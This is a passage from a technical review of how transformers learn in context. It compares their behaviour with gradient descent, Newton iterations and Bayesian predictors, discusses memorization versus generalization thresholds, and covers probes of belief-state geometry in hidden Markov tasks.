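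Their equations also raise a difficulty for the conjecture. Two layers are enough for the example if each can use a different step size, even if the directions change. A step of size 1 removes the first error and a step of size 10 removes the second. But in their idealized model of training, layers that start with equal step sizes keep them equal. An eight-layer network could then be able to represent an exact solution and still end training with the errors described above, because of optimization rather than a lack of capacity. Real networks start with random weights, which may let their layers learn different step sizes.

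### Better procedures at the same depth

*One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) proves the conjecture in its smallest case, a single layer of linear self-attention. For deeper networks, *Self-Attention as a Covariance Readout* (2026) shows that K layers can approximate K gradient steps on long prompts. This doesn't mean that training teaches a network to do so, and *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) still describes the experimental evidence that training leads to gradient descent as unclear.

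Deeper transformers may in fact do something faster. Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, trained a new output layer for each layer of a transformer, so that they could see how its predictions improved with depth. They compared the results with gradient descent and with iterative Newton, a method that repeatedly improves an estimate M of the inverse of the data matrix S:

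M_new = 2M − MSM

Each iteration squares the fraction of the error that remains. If the first estimate leaves 90% of the error in the low-variance direction, three iterations leave 43%, the same as eight gradient steps, and six iterations leave 0.1%.

The transformer's middle layers each made about as much progress as three Newton iterations, and some made as much progress as hundreds of gradient descent steps. Very unequal input variances slow gradient descent severely but hardly affected the transformer. Fu and colleagues also prove that a transformer can perform k Newton iterations with k layers plus a fixed number of extra ones. A deep transformer can therefore implement a better approximation than ordinary gradient descent. Fu and colleagues mention a later variant of gradient descent that can match Newton's speed, so the boundary between the two methods is not entirely sharp.

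The last layers improved more slowly. Fu and colleagues suggest that training does little to make these layers more precise once the error is small. A similar effect might explain Joo and Klabjan's plateau, because the squared loss penalizes an excess of 0.01 equally after 5 examples and after 50. Neither group tested these explanations.

The choice of procedure also matters for classification. *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* (2026) studies layers that rescale each gradient step. According to its analysis, a network using ordinary gradient descent would need depth exponential in the problem size to reach comparable accuracy.

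The conjecture is unfalsifiable if any procedure a network uses counts as the best its capacity allows. Raj and Reddy (2026), in *When Does Depth Matter For In-Context Learning?*, avoid this problem by deriving the best procedure from stated limits before training anything. They fix how many numbers in total a linear-attention transformer can extract from a prompt, and ask whether extracting them over several layers helps.

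For linear regression with a Gaussian prior, a network loses nothing by choosing all its measurements in advance, because the remaining uncertainty depends on which quantities it measures and not on the values it finds. Raj and Reddy contrast this with a prior shaped like a binary tree, in which each task follows one path from the root to a leaf. A tree with three levels has seven coordinates, but only the three on the path matter for any one task. A three-layer network can measure the root coordinate, use the result to choose the next branch, and repeat, whereas a one-layer network must choose its three measurements before it knows the path. Trained transformers reproduced the theory's quantitative predictions. Here the prior and the limit on communication together predict when a shallow network will fall short.

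### Two ways to resume a sequence

Daniels, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall*, found a different kind of deviation, in which a network uses evidence for one prediction but not for the next. Their data come from systems that each move a point in five dimensions by applying the same rotation or reflection at every step. Each training sequence interleaves segments from up to 25 systems. Each segment opens with a label identifying its system, but the labels are reassigned in every sequence, so the network has to learn their meaning from context. When a system returns, it continues from where it stopped.

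In the main test, the network's input contains ten states from each of several systems, then the label of one of them, then that system's continuation. The network must use the label to predict the first state of the continuation. It can predict the second state without the label, by identifying which system would have produced the first. Both predictions can be exact in principle, because ten noise-free states determine a system's rule.

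The network, with 2.4 million parameters, learned to start afresh on new systems after about 2 million training sequences. It also became fairly good at predicting the second state of a resumed segment early in training. Its predictions of the first state stayed poor until more than 10 million sequences, then improved abruptly, at about 15 million with one earlier system and 25 million with five. Larger networks reached this transition sooner, but most reached it at about the same overall loss.

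Daniels and colleagues then altered the test prompts. The middle column of the table gives the result of Bayes' rule for a predictor that assumes labels are always correct, as they were in training.

| Altered prompt | Bayesian predictor | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| The label belongs to a different earlier system | Undefined | First prediction follows the label, later ones follow the observed states |
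| All earlier systems reach the same state when one resumes | Accurate throughout, because the label identifies the system | Accurate for the first state, poor afterwards |
| An unused label precedes the continuation of an old system | Treats it as a new system | Continues the old system until about 30 million training sequences, then partly restarts |
| An old label precedes a new system | Undefined | First prediction follows the label, later ones treat the system as new |

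The second row shows the clearest departure from Bayesian prediction. With two systems, the error on the second state was near 1, compared with about 0.01 on ordinary prompts, even though the label identified which system had resumed. The next prediction was still much worse than usual, although by then the second state had also revealed the system. In the third row, the network's error rises late in training because the network begins to predict as the Bayesian predictor would.

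Daniels and colleagues call the use of observed states "Bayesian" and contrast it with recall by label. But a full Bayesian predictor uses both kinds of evidence, and in their task it would rely on the label for every state in the segment. On ordinary prompts the label and the states agree, so a network that neglects the label after the first state loses little accuracy. The loss appears in the errors on later states, which grew with the number of earlier systems, while the error on the first state stayed at about 0.015.

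They also removed connections from a trained network to find the smallest sets that could still make each prediction. Of 32,936 connections, 200 were enough for reasonable accuracy on the first state and 40 were enough on the second, and the two sets did not overlap. This supports the idea of separate mechanisms, but the network came from an earlier training run with a different distribution of systems, and the pruning used only one arrangement of systems.

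A similar order appeared in a test of English-to-Spanish translation on saved training checkpoints of the language model OLMo-2 7B. The prompt gave two examples marked only "X:" and "Y:". Accuracy on the first token of the answer jumped at around 50,000 training steps, while accuracy on the second was higher and rose gradually. The gap disappeared when the labels named the languages. A correct first token shows that the answer is in Spanish, so any predictor unsure of the task, including a Bayesian one, would predict the second token more accurately.

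Bayes' rule does not predict the separation in the artificial task. It gives the best forecast from the available evidence, regardless of the order in which a network learns to use that evidence. Daniels and colleagues suggest that training explains the separation, because a mechanism that works on most tokens soon reduces the average loss, which weakens the pressure to develop a better one. Only the first state of a resumed segment requires the label, and with five systems an average segment contains about 20 states. Their explanation fits the order of events, but they proposed it after observing that order. If this explanation is right, training on much shorter segments should make recall by label emerge earlier.

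## Models trained on a limited set of tasks, and the resource-rational account

The order in which transformers develop different abilities during training may also explain the best-known departure from the Bayes-optimal predictor. Raventós and colleagues trained transformers on a large, fixed set of regression tasks. The memorizing predictor was optimal for this training data, but the transformers behaved like ridge regression and could therefore solve tasks outside the set.

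### The task-diversity threshold

Raventós and colleagues varied the number of tasks used to generate the training sequences, up to about a million. Each task was a list of eight coefficients drawn from a Gaussian distribution, and each sequence contained 16 noisy examples of one task. The main network had eight layers and trained on 128 million sequences.

With up to about 64 training tasks, the network's error on those tasks was close to the memorizing predictor's, and it did badly on new tasks. With more tasks, its predictions moved towards those of ridge regression. This shift was gradual for any fixed amount of training, so Raventós and colleagues also trained on two and four times as many sequences. With 16,384 tasks, the extra training favoured memorization, as one would expect. With 32,768 tasks, it brought the network closer to ridge regression instead. The task-diversity threshold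 is the number of tasks at which this reversal happens.

Lack of exposure doesn't explain the reversal, because with 32,768 tasks the network still saw about 3,900 sequences from each one. The memorizing predictor also still had an advantage. Fifteen examples provide more than 20 bits of information about a task drawn from the full Gaussian distribution, while identifying one of 32,768 tasks takes only 15 bits. By the end of a prompt, the memorizing predictor can therefore usually recover the exact coefficients, while ridge regression still only estimates them.

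Raventós and colleagues tested whether the network had stored the tasks imprecisely. The transformer did better on new tasks than a predictor that replaced each task in the memorizing prior with a Gaussian cloud around it, even when they chose the cloud width that worked best on new tasks.

The threshold also depends on the network and on how it is trained.

| Change | Effect on the threshold |
|---|---|
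| 8, 16 or 32 coefficients per task | Roughly 16,000, 33,000 and 66,000 tasks |
| Four narrower layers instead of eight | Falls to between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks |
| More width or depth in the four-layer network | Rises |
| More width in the eight-layer network | No change |
| Stronger weight decay (a penalty on large weights) | Falls, but predictions get worse |

The results for the four-layer network suggest that limited capacity favours generalization. But capacity can't be the whole explanation, because the threshold for the eight-layer network didn't change with width. Raventós and colleagues suggest that training is implicitly biased against the memorizing predictor. Calling the outcome non-Bayesian, as they do, doesn't explain why training produces one predictor instead of the other.

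### Transient generalization

With an intermediate number of tasks, a network may show transient generalization, behaving like the generalizing predictor for part of training and then switching to memorizing. Panwar and colleagues saw signs of this in regression, and Singh and colleagues saw a similar change in classification. Aswadi and colleagues also saw transient generalization in their recovered posteriors, with 32 urns, 32 regression tasks or 8 Markov chains.

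Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, studied the change in two-layer transformers with 2.65 million parameters. Networks trained on 128 or fewer tasks ended up close to the memorizing predictor, and those trained on 362 or more ended up close to ridge regression. With 16 to 128 tasks, the error on new tasks fell towards that of ridge regression during training and then rose. The threshold was far lower than for the eight-layer network, where it was 16,000 or more tasks, though the two studies also used different noise levels and criteria.

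They also recorded every network's predictions on the same 512 sequences throughout training, and looked for the directions in which those predictions varied most. The second most important direction roughly matched the difference between the memorizing and generalizing predictors, although the analysis had used neither. Networks trained on few tasks moved straight towards the memorizing predictor. Networks trained on more tasks followed paths that bent further towards the generalizing predictor, ridge regression. But the first two directions accounted for only 27.5% of the variation in the predictions.

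To explain the detour, Carroll and colleagues apply Bayes' rule to the network's weights. In the rest of the literature described so far, the posterior concerns the latent task, given a prompt. Here it concerns the weights, given the training data. For large samples, a theory of such posteriors by the statistician Sumio Watanabe gives the log odds of generalizing weights over memorizing ones as approximately

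(λ_M − λ_G) × log n − (L_G − L_M) × n

where n is the number of training samples, L is the average loss of each solution, and λ measures its complexity. The complexity term grows with log n and the loss term with n, so a simpler solution with higher loss can be favoured at first but must eventually lose. Suppose the memorizing weights have a λ higher by 10 and a loss lower by 0.01 nats (units of natural-log loss). The posterior switches to them after about 9,100 samples. If more training tasks halve the difference in loss, the switch comes after about 19,800.

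The local learning coefficient, λ, works like a count of the parameters that matter. One estimates it by making small random changes to the trained weights and measuring how much the loss rises. For networks that had memorized their tasks, the estimate increased with the number of tasks and passed the estimate for ridge regression at about the point where transient generalization began, as the account requires. However, it stopped rising beyond 32 tasks, which Carroll and colleagues didn't expect. They suspect that the networks trained on more than 32 tasks had memorized them incompletely.

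The account doesn't explain the threshold. If the posterior always ends up favouring the lower loss, networks trained on 362 tasks should eventually move away from ridge regression, and they didn't. Carroll and colleagues list limited capacity, insufficient training and a loss of plasticity (the ability to keep learning) as possible reasons. Gradient training may also differ from Bayesian inference over weights. The formula was meant only as a qualitative guide to training, so it doesn't predict a number of training steps that an experiment could check.

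### Optimal behaviour under constraints

Wurgaft and colleagues attempt a quantitative version. They draw on rational analysis, which the psychologist John Anderson introduced to explain behaviour as an optimal adaptation to an environment, given the learner's goal and limits. Lieder and Griffiths (2020) call a related approach resource-rational analysis and describe human cognition as the optimal use of limited computational resources. For example, a shopper who rounds every price to the nearest dollar gets the wrong total, but rounding may still be the best use of her limited attention.

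For a transformer, the environment is the distribution of training data and the goal is a low training loss. The limits come from the architecture and the optimization. Wurgaft and colleagues assume two limits, a preference for simple solutions and inefficient use of data, and ask how an ideal learner with these limits would divide its confidence between the memorizing predictor M and the generalizing predictor G.

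They trained networks on between 4 and 4,096 tasks in three settings: urns and linear regression, which appeared earlier, and classification. In classification, a prompt lists noisy items labelled 0 or 1 and ends with an unlabelled item. M ignores the rest of the prompt and labels this item by comparing it with all the items in the training set, while G copies labels from similar items in the prompt.

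The predicted forecast is a weighted average:

forecast = w × M + (1 − w) × G

Both M and G are Bayesian predictors that update on the prompt, and the weight w is the learner's posterior probability for M after training. This makes the model hierarchical. The weight follows from the log odds η:

w = 1 / (1 + e^(−η))

η = γN^(1−α)ΔL − ΔK^β

Here N is the number of training steps, and α, β and γ are fitted constants. The first term represents the evidence from training, and the second represents the initial preference for the simpler predictor.

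**Evidence.** ΔL is the average loss of G minus that of M on sequences from the training tasks. An ideal Bayesian learner would add this difference to the log odds for every sequence, so its evidence for M would grow in proportion to N. Neural networks learn more slowly, and their loss typically falls towards its limit like 1/N^α. Wurgaft and colleagues add up this excess loss over training, which gives a total proportional to N^(1−α), and use it to estimate the effective number of samples. With α = 0.5, a hundred times as many steps provide only ten times as much evidence. The argument motivates the exponent but does not strictly derive it. They also treat their constant γ as fixed, although it includes the loss of a predictor, which varies with the number of tasks.

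**Complexity.** The prior probability of a predictor Q is proportional to 2^(−K(Q)^β), where K(Q) is its Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. ΔK^β is ln 2 × (K_M^β − K_G^β). Nobody can compute Kolmogorov complexity exactly, so Wurgaft and colleagues wrote each predictor in Python, compressed the code and any stored data with four standard programs, and used the smallest compressed size as their estimate. M stores the parameters of every training task, so its file grows with the number of tasks, while G's file stays the same size. The exponent β converts program length into difficulty for a transformer. For files of 10,000 and 2,500 bits, K_M^β − K_G^β is 7,500 if β = 1 but 50 if β = 0.5.

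The two terms balance at the step

N* = [ΔK^β / (γΔL)]^(1/(1−α))

after which M has more weight than G. If α = 0.5, the outer exponent is 2, so halving ΔL makes the transition take four times as long. Doubling the complexity term has the same effect. The table shows this for made-up values, with a complexity term of 6 and γΔL equal to 0.02 or 0.01.

| Training steps | Weight on M, γΔL = 0.02 | Weight on M, γΔL = 0.01 |
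|---|---|---|
| 22,500 | 0.047 | 0.011 |
| 90,000 | 0.500 | 0.047 |
| 202,500 | 0.953 | 0.182 |
| 360,000 | 0.998 | 0.500 |

This explains both phenomena. With few tasks, M takes little space to store and is much more accurate than G, so the network adopts it almost at once. With an intermediate number, the network generalizes for a while before it memorizes. With many tasks, M takes a lot of space to store and is only slightly more accurate than G on each sequence, so the transition may require much more training than the experiment includes. On this view, the threshold reported by Raventós and colleagues depends on how long the network is trained.

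### How well the formula fits

Wurgaft and colleagues fitted one set of values for α, β and γ to the transformers' predictions for each combination of setting, network width, prompt length and task dimension. Each set had to cover many checkpoints from each of 11 training runs, each with a different number of tasks. Fitting the mixing weight separately at every checkpoint would often require more than 900 parameters for the same data.

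| Setting | Agreement with the transformer's predictions | Correlation of w with the transformer's measured position between G and M |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | Mean R² of 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Urns | Mean rank correlation of 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Classification | Mean agreement of 0.92 | 0.98 |

They used 80% of the combinations of task number and training step for fitting and kept 20% for testing. The fit was good on both, but the test points came from the same grid as the fitted ones, so predicting them was largely interpolation.

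These figures are impressive for three parameters fitted to 11 runs, although the task is easier than it may seem. The transformer is close to either M or G in most of the grid, so the formula mainly has to place the boundary between them correctly. Wurgaft and colleagues also left out the earliest part of training, when neither predictor describes the network. The formula gives an untrained network almost all its weight on G, as if it could already generalize. They based the cut-off on how well the best mixture of M and G fitted the network, with a tolerance of 10% or 20% that they chose by judgement.

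Removing any of the three parameters made the fit worse. Without α, the predicted memorization came much too fast, and without β, the penalty on complexity was much too severe. These ablations show that this formula needs all three parameters. They don't show that it is better than a three-parameter formula that assumes nothing about complexity, such as an S-shaped curve in the logarithms of N and the number of tasks.

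### Which limits were set in advance

If a researcher can choose the limits freely, any behaviour can be optimal. For any predictor a network learns, the researcher can define a penalty that is low for that predictor and high for all others, which makes the network's choice the best possible one. The shopper who rounds prices is making good use of her attention if it is scarce, but if she had added up every price exactly, one could explain that too by saying that errors were serious. It therefore matters, as before, whether the researcher sets a limit in advance or fits it to the results.

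Wurgaft and colleagues set some parts of their account in advance but not others.

| Part of the account | How they set it |
|---|---|
| The predictors M and G | Calculated exactly, but chosen because earlier studies had found networks that resembled them |
| The difference in loss, ΔL | Calculated without looking at the network |
| The program lengths | Measured by compression, with a manual correction in three conditions |
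| α, β and γ | Fitted to the network's predictions |
| The schedule for the learning rate | Not in the formula |

The manual correction is an example of the problem. In classification with 16-dimensional items, networks trained on few tasks memorized them. M and G had similar losses and their code compressed to about the same size, so the formula did not favour M. Wurgaft and colleagues multiplied the code size of G by five in these three conditions only, which made the fit good. They report this and treat it as a limitation of their complexity measure. Copying a label from the prompt may well be hard for a transformer, but the evidence for that here was the same memorization that the difficulty was supposed to explain.

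A short Python program isn't necessarily easy for a transformer to implement. The compressed files leave out the software library that both predictors call, so the library's operations add nothing to the measured program length, however difficult they would be for attention layers. Wurgaft and colleagues call the assumed link between a program's length and how hard it is for a transformer to implement a crucial limitation.

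The exponent β is supposed to describe the transformer, and it changes sensibly with the network's width. Wurgaft and colleagues found that the fitted β fell exponentially as the feed-forward layers got wider. A smaller β means a weaker penalty on complexity and more memorization, which agrees with the finding that extra capacity raised the threshold in the four-layer networks of Raventós and colleagues. So far, β only summarizes separate fits. It would have independent support if the curve fitted on small networks gave the right β for a much larger one.

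The parameter α has a different weakness. It measures how inefficiently the network learns, unlike a limit on memory or attention, which a learner has to work around. Calling the network optimal given its inefficiency therefore includes part of the shortfall in the definition of the optimum. But the formula takes α from the shape of the loss curve, so one could measure it there and then check whether the same value predicts the shift from G to M. Wurgaft and colleagues instead fitted α to the shift itself.

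Carroll and colleagues face a similar question about grokking, in which a network first memorizes its training data and only later generalizes. Their main formula can't produce a move from a complex solution to a simpler one, but they note that the smaller terms they left out could describe it. If so, the general framework allows moves in both directions, and only a specific calculation of the terms could rule either one out.

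### Predictions made from the formula

The best reply to the objection is to predict something the fit didn't already contain. Wurgaft and colleagues offer three such predictions, which differ considerably in strength.

The first prediction is that the network's position between G and M should follow an S-shaped curve when plotted against N^(1−α). It did, but the curve for each training run had three further fitted parameters, including the height at which it levelled off. The second prediction is that behaviour should change rapidly near the point where the two predictors have equal weight. This test adds little to the first, because any S-shaped curve is steepest at its midpoint and the change was measured on the curves already fitted.

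The third, more demanding prediction is that the time to memorization should grow faster than the number of tasks, because adding tasks increases the complexity term and decreases ΔL. Wurgaft and colleagues tested this on urns. 100,000 steps were enough for up to 128 tasks, but they trained with 256 tasks for 2 million steps and with 512 tasks for 10 million. The transition time did grow faster than the number of tasks, and it followed the predicted curve well at first. At the last two points, the networks moved towards memorization more slowly than predicted.

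Growth of this kind supports a trade-off between loss and complexity, but it isn't specific to this formula. Under Carroll and colleagues' account, the transition would also be delayed more and more as the loss difference shrinks and the complexity difference grows. The two formulas differ in the size of the effect. In the examples above, halving the loss difference multiplies the transition time by four under one formula and by just over two under the other. An experiment that changed the loss difference while holding task complexity fixed could distinguish them.

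The results of those long runs also depended on the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. With a constant learning rate, networks often stopped partway between G and M, although the formula predicts that they should end at M. Gradually lowering the rate, known as annealing, brought them closer to the predicted path. Wurgaft and colleagues suggest an analogy with random search methods that find the best solution only if they are "cooled" slowly.

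The benefit was not reliable. In linear regression, annealing worked when the learning rate was warmed up from zero over 500 steps, but failed when the warm-up took 5,000. In some conditions, longer training also led back to a plateau. The formula can't explain the difference, because neither the data nor the complexity of the predictors had changed. Wurgaft and colleagues accept that their present assumptions don't cover it. Optimization is one of the three idealizations described at the start, and here its failure determines whether the account's prediction holds.

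### More than two predictors, and new tasks

Restricting the account to M and G keeps it simple, and the analysis by Carroll and colleagues gives this restriction some independent support, but the restriction doesn't work for every kind of data. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) compares networks trained on Markov chains with four Bayesian predictors. Two memorize the training chains and two generalize. In each pair, one predictor uses only how often each state has occurred, and the other also uses which state follows which.

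These networks passed through distinct stages, and their training loss plateaued near the losses of particular predictors. The predictors that use only state frequencies aren't optimal for this data, because they ignore the order of the states. They resemble the coarser predictors that matched small networks in earlier experiments. Wurgaft and colleagues expected their model to extend easily to the four-predictor case. It probably does, but researchers first have to know which coarse predictors to include. If they find them by looking at the trained networks, the account can explain when a network moves from one predictor to the next but not why it uses those predictors at all.

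The fits also cover only prompts from training tasks, although the threshold was interesting because of the ability to solve new tasks. New tasks would test the formula's assumption that the weight w depends on training but not on the prompt. This assumption seems hard to justify, because a learner unsure whether M or G was right would treat the prompt as further evidence.

If the coins have biases of 0.2 and 0.8 and training has left a weight of 0.9 on M, then after 60 heads in 100 tosses the formula forecasts heads with probability 0.9 × 0.800 + 0.1 × 0.598 = 0.780. But G gives that sequence a probability about 8,500 times as high as M does, so a learner that updated the weight on this evidence would cut it to about 0.001 and forecast 0.598. The two forecasts usually differ little on prompts from training tasks, because M predicts those well, so good fits there can't show which rule a network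 follows. On regression prompts that also came from new tasks, Aswadi and colleagues recovered samples that matched neither reference posterior, so a mixture of M and G may not be enough to explain how the network behaves on them.

### Does memorization continue above the threshold?

To check whether their networks above the threshold had just not trained for long enough, Raventós and colleagues trained the four-layer network for 2 million steps, four times as long as before, and the threshold didn't move. Below it, the step at which the network came closest to ridge regression grew roughly as M^0.47, where M is the number of tasks, so doubling M delayed that step by about 40%. Above 1,024 tasks, the networks instead kept approaching ridge regression until training ended. Raventós and colleagues took this as evidence of a real change in how the networks learn, and they expect the shift between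 the two predictors to become perfectly sharp with unlimited data.

Wurgaft and colleagues present their own regression results as a refutation. They measured relative distance, which runs from 0 at G to 1 at M. With 256 and 512 tasks, their networks still behaved mostly like G after 100,000 steps, but relative distance rose throughout training. They infer that the networks would memorize with enough training.

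The two sets of measurements are compatible, because a network can approach both predictors while its relative distance shifts towards M. Suppose that M and G are 1 unit apart and that a network is 0.6 from G and 1.2 from M, which gives a relative distance of 0.2. Later it is 0.5 from G and 0.9 from M, which gives 0.3. The network has moved closer to G, which is ridge regression, as Raventós and colleagues observed, but its distance to M has fallen by more. Wurgaft and colleagues' networks did approach both predictors in this way. The disagreement is about what would happen afterwards. A rising relative-distance curve can level off before it reaches M, as some of Wurgaft and colleagues' curves did under a constant learning rate.

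The urn experiments are better evidence for eventual memorization, since networks given 256 and 512 tasks made the transition when trained long enough. No comparable result exists for regression with tens of thousands of tasks. In the formula, ΔL approaches zero as M and G come to agree, so N* can become too large for anyone to observe the transition. If that is the explanation, experiments could not in practice distinguish a permanent threshold from a very late transition.

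### Generalization as underfitting

In *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, Turnbull and Simon (2026) offer a rival explanation that doesn't involve competition between two predictors. They studied the same regression problem with kernel machines, which predict from a fixed measure of similarity between inputs and, unlike neural networks, don't learn new features during training. As the number of training samples grew, the kernel machines learned the memorizing solution in stages, first the parts that depend on simple statistics of the training tasks and then the parts that depend on more complicated ones. Stopping early gives approximately the generalizing solution, so the paper describes learning it as "really just underfitting the memorizing solution".

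The best predictor that is linear in the observed targets depends only on the mean and covariance of the task prior, and for a Gaussian prior it is ridge regression. A thousand tasks drawn from the Gaussian have almost the same mean and covariance as the full distribution, with a typical error of about 0.03 in each entry. A learner that has picked up only these statistics can't distinguish the finite set from the full distribution, which helps to explain why stopping early should produce ridge regression. To memorize the individual tasks, the learner needs finer statistics.

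This would explain why a network that underfits should end up with the true distribution of tasks, which the preference for simplicity only partly explains. The theory also derives the order of learning from the properties of the kernel, whereas Wurgaft and colleagues infer the strength of the complexity penalty from the networks' behaviour. A kernel machine isn't a transformer, but Turnbull and Simon report that trained transformers also memorize tasks through the higher-order statistics that their theory identifies.

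Transformers can learn more about the distribution of tasks than its mean and covariance. Raventós and colleagues repeated their experiment with coefficients drawn from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a Gaussian. Above the threshold, the networks learned the optimal predictor for that distribution, which isn't ridge regression. They must have learned something about the distribution's shape without identifying the individual tasks. A theory of successive statistics can allow for this if networks learn the shape before the individual tasks.

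The two accounts imply different behavior in networks partway through the transition. If Wurgaft and colleagues are right, a mixture of M and G should describe such a network. If the network is instead learning increasingly fine statistics, its predictions should match those of a prior that shares some of the training set's higher-order statistics but not its exact tasks. In that case, there may not be a mixture of M and G that reproduces its predictions.

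## Evidence from inside the network

Wurgaft and colleagues estimated how strongly transformers prefer simple predictors by fitting a penalty to the networks' forecasts. Some limits, such as which tokens a transformer can combine in a single layer, follow from its design and don't need to be fitted. If such a limit implies a particular departure from Bayes' rule, researchers can derive it and look for it in the network's activations, the lists of numbers that pass from layer to layer.

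### Updating a belief after each token

Most of this work uses hidden Markov models, because exact prediction then requires updating a belief after every token. Suppose someone tosses one of two coins, which land heads with probability 0.8 and 0.2. Before each toss she swaps the coins with probability 0.1, and an observer sees only heads and tails. The hidden state is the coin in use. The observer's belief state is the probability that each coin is in use, given the tosses so far.

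Write b for the belief, as a row of probabilities. Let T(x) be the table whose entry in row i and column j is the probability of moving from state i to state j and producing token x. Bayes' rule gives

b_new = b T(x) / (sum of the entries of b T(x))

For heads, the table's rows are (0.72, 0.02) and (0.08, 0.18). The first entry is the probability that the 0.8 coin stays in use and lands heads, 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. If the observer starts with (0.5, 0.5), a first head gives (0.40, 0.10), and dividing by their sum, 0.5, gives (0.8, 0.2). A second head gives (0.592, 0.052), or (0.919, 0.081) after dividing by the new sum. The probability of the 0.8 coin then rises to 0.953 if the third toss is heads and falls to 0.559 if it is tails.

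Every update starts from the previous belief, so the effect of a token depends on what came before it. The first head raises the probability by 0.3, and the third raises it by only 0.034.

With three hidden states, each belief is a point in a triangle, and each corner represents certainty about one state. The points that different sequences can produce form a pattern called the belief-state geometry. For a family of models called Mess3, this pattern is often a fractal.

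### What a linear probe can show

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, looked for this pattern in four-layer transformers trained only to predict the next token. They used a linear probe, a regression that maps activations to the exact belief after each sequence. On Mess3, the mapped activations reproduced the fractal. The result held when they fitted the probe on 20% of the inputs and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the mapped points collapsed to the centre of the triangle.

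Their second process repeatedly generates two random bits, then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 otherwise. It has 36 belief states, many of which give the same forecast for the next token. Distances between the mapped activations correlated much more strongly with distances between exact beliefs (R² of 0.95) than with distances between next-token forecasts (0.31). The network had therefore kept information that is useful only for predicting later tokens, although the pattern appeared only when the probe used the activations of all layers together.

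A successful probe shows that a belief is available in the activations in a simple form, but not that the network uses the belief or obtained it by Bayes' rule. In the coin example, the forecast of heads is 0.26 + 0.48b, where b is now the probability of the 0.8 coin. A network that stores an accurate forecast therefore also stores the belief, however it arrived at the forecast. Beliefs and next-token probabilities are linearly equivalent in Mess3 too, so the fractal is weaker evidence than it looks. Shai and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test whether the network performs Bayesian updates. They also cite a transformer with hand-picked weights that predicts the three-bit process perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly.

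Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, applied probes to six pretrained language models as they read 20,000-letter sequences from 40 hidden Markov processes. The best probe for each pairing of model and process had an R² between 0.83 and 0.99. But in most of the process families, probes also scored surprisingly well on sequences without the process's longer-range structure, so a high R² means little without such controls. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) likewise reports an R² only about 0.08 higher for its network than for a control network that had seen the same eight hidden states but had not learned how one state constrains the next.

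A model's forecasts can also be less accurate than its activations would allow. Typical forecasts from Qwen3.5-9B, one of the language models, were about as accurate as those of a predictor that uses only the last three to five letters. In most combinations of model and process, a readout trained on intermediate activations predicted better than the model's own output. Some of the gap between the models' forecasts and the Bayesian ones may therefore arise when the network turns its activations into a forecast, though the readout had an advantage because it was trained on the true probabilities.

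To test whether the models use the beliefs, Balcells and colleagues replaced the activations that encoded one belief with those for another. The forecasts moved towards what the new belief implied, while inserting random beliefs had no such effect. This is direct evidence about the computation, unlike that of Aswadi and colleagues, who recover a network's beliefs from the tokens it generates. But a different belief usually implies different next-token probabilities, so the intervention may work through those probabilities alone.

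### What one layer of attention can compute

None of these results explains how a transformer could carry out the update. A recurrent network could apply the rule one token at a time, but an attention layer processes all positions at once. When it computes its output for the third toss, it can use what the previous layer stored for the first two, but not the belief it is computing at the same time for the second.

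Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, worked out what the update would look like under this restriction. If the layer can read earlier tokens only separately, each token can add its own correction to the starting belief, but no correction can depend on the others. For a sequence of tokens z₁ to z_d, their constrained belief is

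r = π + Σ (π T^(|zₛ) T^(d−s) − π), with the sum over s from 1 to d

Here π is the long-run probability of each hidden state, π T^(|zₛ) is the belief after seeing token zₛ alone, and T^(d−s) carries that belief forward to the present. (The paper's appendix normalizes T^(|z) row by row, which for Mess3 changes the length of each correction but not its direction.)

For the two coins, a head adds 0.3 to the probability that the 0.8 coin is in use, and a tail subtracts 0.3. Each of these changes is multiplied by 0.8 with every further toss, because the coins may have been swapped.

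| Tosses | Exact belief in the 0.8 coin | Constrained belief |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | 0.800 | 0.800 |
| Heads, heads | 0.919 | 1.040 |
| Heads, heads, heads | 0.953 | 1.232 |
| Heads, heads, tails | 0.559 | 0.632 |
| Heads, tails, heads | 0.753 | 0.752 |
| Tails, heads, heads | 0.840 | 0.848 |

The constrained belief counts overlapping evidence more than once, so it can exceed 1 and isn't always a probability.

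Mess3 has three states and three tokens. Each state produces its own token with probability α and each of the other two with probability (1 − α)/2. At every step, the process moves to each of the other states with probability x. The formula implies that a token's influence is multiplied by 1 − 3x at each step. With x = 0.15, a token one, two or three steps back should have 0.55, 0.30 or 0.17 times the influence of the current token.

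Piotrowski and colleagues trained transformers with one attention layer followed by one feed-forward layer on about 15 million tokens for each setting of α and x. In the setting they examined most closely (x = 0.15 and α = 0.6), the attention weights depended almost entirely on distance and closely followed the predicted decay. The vectors that attention added for the three tokens pointed to the corners of a triangle, as the formula requires. The formula also implies that a vector is shorter where attention gives its token more weight. The first token got an unusually large weight from the second position, and its vector was correspondingly short.

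The activations between attention and the feed-forward layer formed a fractal that resembled the constrained belief-state geometry and differed visibly from the exact one. The match was close for α between 0.2 and 0.6 and got gradually worse outside that range. The evidence for this match is mostly plots, with no numerical error for the geometry as a whole. The token embeddings, which are the inputs to attention, also had the predicted directions, except at the first two positions, where they pointed the opposite way. The researchers don't know why.

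The feed-forward layer then restored a pattern close to the exact one. It works on each position separately, so it can't collect more evidence and can only reshape the result of attention. In the coin table, for example, a larger constrained belief always goes with a larger exact belief, so a suitable curve could turn one into the other. In the trained transformers, the layer stretched some regions and compressed others, but the paper doesn't derive this transformation.

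### How much the architecture explains

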